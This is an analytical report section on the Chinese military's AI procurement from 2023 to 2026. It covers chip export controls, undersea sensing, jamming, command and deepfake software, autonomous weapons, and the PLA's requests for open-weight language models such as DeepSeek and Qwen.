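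### Huawei chips and the effect of the controls

Chinese military buyers have also turned to domestic chips. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, examined several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found that more contractors claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. Reuters could not confirm this trend, but it found demand for Huawei chips, and some use of them, among PLA-affiliated organizations, according to the Taipei Times. CSET had found no such orders in 2020, so this is a real change. Its size is uncertain, partly because a "domestic" label can be misleading. WireScreen found that military units often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands so that the purchase looked Chinese.

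The 2021 forecast that a chip shortage would slow the PLA's adoption of AI depended on China still struggling to make its own chips, and it seems to be. David Feith, who supports US chip export controls, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called China's gap in computing power "substantial" and attributed it largely to the controls (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*).

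It is less clear that the PLA itself faced a significant shortage. The best evidence of a shortage comes from the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, some of its tenders for American technology failed, and it had to readvertise them in a different form. Costello told The New York Times that military buyers had lowered some technical requirements and taken about a year to adapt, using new intermediaries, including shell companies. This is good evidence that the controls made chips slower and more expensive to get. But delays in getting servers do not necessarily delay weapons, and WireScreen did not measure the effect on finished military systems.

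Nvidia argues that the export controls make no difference to the PLA. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China had enough domestic chips for all its military needs, "with millions to spare", and dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". Nvidia wants to sell to China, and "a few dozen" is hard to reconcile with 177 records that name the A100, even if many of those chips never arrived. Still, its argument about scale has some merit, because many of the requests that outsiders have described are for a handful of servers. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Even with Huawei's limited output, China could supply many projects of that size if the PLA had priority and could adapt its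 software.

McFaul and Bresnick, who favor tighter controls, acknowledge that many PLA notices require domestic technology and that the public documents don't show how many American chips the PLA uses. Their strongest argument concerns civilian companies. The PLA adopts AI models from Chinese commercial laboratories, and many of those models were trained on American chips. If the controls hold back the laboratories, they also hold back the military, whatever chips it buys for itself. In April 2026, the analyst Kyle Chan testified that Chinese laboratories were short of computing power because of both the controls and a lack of capital, and that their best models were several months or more behind the American ones.

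That would delay the PLA too, but perhaps only modestly. Using a model takes much less computing power than training it, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that openly available models reduce the requirement further. The paper is about factories, where it expects China to build advantages in AI even if the controls on training chips succeed. The same reasoning plausibly applies to military software that runs a finished model, such as a translation tool. It applies less well to work that needs a lot of computing power, such as training new models or simulating weapons.

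The number of AI contracts rose by 20 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the controls were in force, so the controls did not stop the PLA from buying more AI. But without them the PLA might have bought even more, or bought better systems for the same money, so the increase doesn't show that the controls had no effect.

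## What the PLA sought and fielded from 2023 to 2026

Award notices show what the PLA bought, but often give little more than a title and a price. Requests for proposals (RFPs) give more detail because a unit has to describe what it wants before companies can bid. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul published in February 2026, examines more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024. There is much less evidence about which of these systems arrived, worked and reached the units that would use them.

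The study does not provide the figures needed to update the breakdown of the 2020 contracts by application. CSET found the RFPs with the same word list, language model and broad definition that it had used for award notices, and read a large subset of them by hand. Many were vague or combined several tasks, so CSET did not count them by task and only points out areas where requests seemed to cluster. It also left most requests for vehicles, robots, satellites and chips to later papers, although vehicles were the largest group in 2020. Readers cannot check the quotations, because the RFPs are no longer online and CSET withheld the references due to the documents' sensitivity.

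Comparing the RFPs with the awards doesn't show what share of RFPs led to contracts, either. There are about three RFPs for every award notice CSET found from the same two years, but one project can account for two RFPs if a unit publishes its intention to buy and later a tender. The awards also include purchases by state-owned companies and omit some from early 2023.

Most of the RFPs had fairly small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many cheap projects and expecting some to fail. That is plausible for something like a new sonar algorithm. But short deadlines also suit ready-made goods, and many of the RFPs were for equipment to guard bases. One was for more than 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses, which a supplier could deliver in a few months without experimenting. Many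 RFPs also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes young companies that might have new ideas. CSET found no RFPs for major weapons systems.

### Undersea sensing and vehicles

Navies find quiet submarines mainly by listening for them, and seawater bends sound by an amount that depends on its temperature, salinity and depth. A good detection system therefore needs a map of these conditions, a record of normal background noise, and software that can recognize a submarine. According to CSET, PLA units asked for AI to identify targets in sonar data, help torpedoes home in, and build 3D images of small underwater objects. They also asked for models of ocean noise, salinity and thermoclines (layers where the temperature changes quickly with depth).

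Ocean mapping has many civilian uses, and CSET assumed a military purpose because the buyer was the PLA. The torpedo and submarine requests have a clear military purpose, so they are more direct evidence of the PLA's interest in hunting submarines than most of the 2020 undersea contracts.

China is also gathering the kind of data that such software needs. *China's Weaponization of Dual-Use Research Vessels for Undersea Data Dominance* (Macias, Chang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the movements of more than 200 research ships and compared China's with those of 47 other countries. The Chinese ships spent a significantly larger share of their time on the high seas near critical infrastructure such as cables, with a notable increase in 2024. US Navy officials have testified that readings of temperature, salinity and currents help the PLA Navy use its sonar more effectively. However, a ship's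 position doesn't show what the ship measured or whether the data went into an AI system.

The main new evidence on vehicles comes from a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, where the PLA displayed large uncrewed underwater vehicles, including one marked AJX002. In 2021, Fedasiuk had described the Chinese fleet as mostly experiments and prototypes with short endurance. The parade showed that China was building larger vehicles, but not how far they travel, whether they can find a submarine, how many the navy has or where it uses them.

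American concern about China's undersea forces had grown by late 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's efforts to narrow the American undersea lead. *China "eroding" U.S. military subsea advantage* (Demarest, 2026) quotes a similar view of China's missile submarines and underwater drones: "they are pushing and pushing and pushing, and they're doing it quickly."

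China could narrow the gap with the United States in undersea warfare and still be well behind. A report described in The Star's *Why submarine attacks may prove to be the Achilles’ heel* (2026) found that the PLA Navy still lags, which leaves its new aircraft carriers vulnerable. Progress on detection will probably be slow because, according to Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), the laws of physics still keep the seas far from transparent. Better software can pick out a faint sound from the noise around it only if that sound reaches the sensor.

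### Jamming, satellites and cyber operations

In 2020, only one of the seven electronic warfare contracts with identifiable buyers mentioned jamming in its title. In 2023 and 2024, PLA units explicitly asked for AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, and for a library of algorithms to disrupt other signals. They also wanted algorithms to protect their own links from jamming, which fits the view of Fedasiuk and colleagues that the PLA's networks would share the weaknesses of the American ones. These requests don't establish that interest in jamming grew, because they come from RFPs, which describe the task, while the 2020 contracts come from award notices, which may give only a vague title.

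The requests about space are harder to interpret. PLA units wanted algorithms to determine a satellite's orbit more precisely, detect unusual changes in it, and let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones. Both an attacker and an operator trying to avoid collisions would need these abilities. CSET acknowledges that these RFPs were short, that "algorithm" may simply have meant orbital mechanics, and that the Chinese word for "target" can refer to any object picked up by a sensor.

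The evidence that China has broken into American networks is much better. According to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese cyberespionage campaigns such as Volt Typhoon "burrowed into" US critical infrastructure in 2024. The Pentagon concluded that these campaigns had demonstrated capabilities that could disrupt the US military in a war. So China clearly has the intention and some ability to attack these networks. It is unclear how much AI contributes to that ability, since skilled hackers can break into networks without it.

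### Command software and influence operations

Command and control is a major theme in the later RFPs, though "Harnessed Lightning" found only 15 contracts for it and made no forecast about it. PLA units wanted decision support systems, which gather information and propose options to a commander. One request was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire, much like the American combat cloud.

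Other systems would collect news and social media posts from around the world to predict unrest, political tensions and the course of major events. These predictions are likely to be least reliable in crises between nuclear powers, when they matter most, because such crises are rare and a model has few past cases to learn from. CSET worries that Beijing might misread American signals during a crisis if it relied on such software to interpret events.

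CSET suggests that the PLA wants decision support partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgment. Software could help an inexperienced commander by listing options or doing calculations quickly. But an officer who chooses badly between plans may also fail to notice when the software's plan is bad. Keeping a human in charge is a weak safeguard if that person has been taught to defer to the software or has only seconds to disagree.

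According to The Decoder, PLA officers and soldiers already use AI to prepare for combat by simulating virtual battlefields and modeling enemy behavior. Mistakes in a simulation do little harm, so a military could reasonably use AI there years before trusting it in a war. CSET had no information about how well the systems in the RFPs performed, in tests or in operations.

The PLA also wanted AI for psychological warfare. One unit asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, swap people's faces in videos and generate synthetic scenes with sound. Another RFP was for four models to detect fakes and three datasets to test them on. Some of these tools were for use inside China, including portable deepfake systems for Tibet.

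Beijing is reportedly already using generative AI to influence the public in Taiwan, although it may not be using the systems in these RFPs, and the PLA may not run the campaigns. Deepfake software is probably among the easiest of the requested systems to field, because it needs no new sensors or vehicles and civilian companies already sell similar tools. It is much harder to determine whether it changes what people in Taiwan believe.

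### Autonomous weapons

Evidence about lethal autonomous weapons has improved little since 2021, partly because CSET left most of the vehicle RFPs for a later paper. In the 2026 study, PLA units did request some relevant components, such as software to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and ways to pass data within drone swarms. They also requested robotic dogs, but for observation and surveillance. None of this removes the human decision by itself, and neither did the target recognition software of 2021.

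The closest thing to evidence of fielding is the Department of War's report that the PLA had tried to quickly apply lessons from Ukraine about autonomous platforms to its force structure and training. This suggests that autonomous vehicles are moving beyond laboratories, though many of them only scout or carry supplies.

Spectators at the September 2025 parade could not tell whether the uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles on display needed human approval to attack, because the difference may be only a software setting. Outsiders would probably learn of a Chinese autonomous weapon only from a leak, an official statement or its use in a war.

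### Language models, which the 2021 report did not foresee

Fedasiuk and colleagues did not predict that the PLA would want general-purpose language models for its own work, although they used one themselves to check their labels, through a tool built on GPT-3. The text-processing and command software in their dataset consisted of specialized products. By late 2024, PLA units were requesting publicly downloadable models by name.

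In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the procurement notices in the investigation. In the table, the 2025 requests come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the others come from the House committees.

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
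|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM (Zhipu) | A model for a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A cyber training facility for a unit in Anhui |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen (Alibaba) | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
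| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi (Moonshot AI), MiniMax | Development of software and AI agents without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training facility |

Both requests for cyber training facilities mention "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may be stages of a single project. Trainees would practice on computer systems set up for the purpose. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles, and another for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

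These models are attractive to a military because they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, adapt them and run them on their own computers, including on a network with no outside connection. The developer doesn't have to help and may not know. Airbnb and DoorDash, which were also part of the House investigation, said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none. So a PLA request that names DeepSeek is not evidence that the company is working with the military.

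According to the committees, people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

It's hard to tell how widely the PLA uses these models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek use in PRC military and public security systems* found dozens of procurement documents in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek, a tiny share of the notices on a platform that posts about 25,000 a day. But a unit that already has suitable computers can download an open model for free without publishing a notice, so the number of notices could greatly understate how many units use one. Reuters also reviewed procurement notices, but DeepSeek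 and China's defense ministry did not respond to it, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*.

The best evidence of actual use comes from hospitals. According to FDD (2025), the PLA's Central Theater Command said its military hospitals had used DeepSeek to propose treatment plans to doctors. The Jamestown Foundation also found that pilot trials of some military systems were underway. The Pentagon's 2025 report, quoted by DefenseScoop (2025), calls language models "useful for" writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring content for influence operations. It describes China's links between civilian laboratories and the military as an "opportunity" for the PLA to adopt the laboratories' advances, which is a weaker claim than saying the PLA has adopted them.

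The models have improved quickly. The House committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American AI developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own. It performed about as well as an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The PLA could download Zhipu's model like anyone else. Turning it into a reliable military tool would still take work, but the PLA would not have to develop the underlying ability.

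Some of this progress comes from distilling American models, which means training new models on their outputs. The House committees reported that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from leading American models. McFaul and Bresnick mention reports that DeepSeek and other top Chinese laboratories distilled their models from American ones. If the PLA adopts the Chinese models, it benefits indirectly from American research, and export controls on chips do little to prevent this.

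### Obstacles between buying and using AI

Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET study, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and war. In them, Chinese defense experts worried that the PLA lacked good data, sensors and networks. They also doubted that it could test AI systems properly or trust them in combat. The articles predate the PLA's recent interest in DeepSeek and similar models, so the study is partly out of date.

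Language models have eased the data shortage for work with text. A model trained on internet text can translate a document or summarize a report with little or no military training data. A model that identifies foreign submarines by sound still needs recordings of them, which are scarce and secret.

The RFPs suggest that the PLA was still working on the older problems in 2023 and 2024. CSET found requests to combine data from different sensors, move information between incompatible networks, and record the ocean's normal background noise, and units don't usually pay for things that already work well. The short deadlines also leave little time for testing. Water temperatures change with the seasons, for example, so a three-month project can't show that a sonar program works all year.

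The Department of War wrote that China "continues to accelerate its development" of military technology, including AI, and is making steady progress toward its 2027 military goals. The department was judging the direction and pace of China's efforts, and systems in development can still fail before they reach the troops.

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its AI systems have no real combat record. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's readiness for battle, draws partly on firsthand accounts from foreign military operators who had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air and on land. Such encounters can show how well a Chinese crew handles its ship, but they rarely show whether software helped the captain make decisions.
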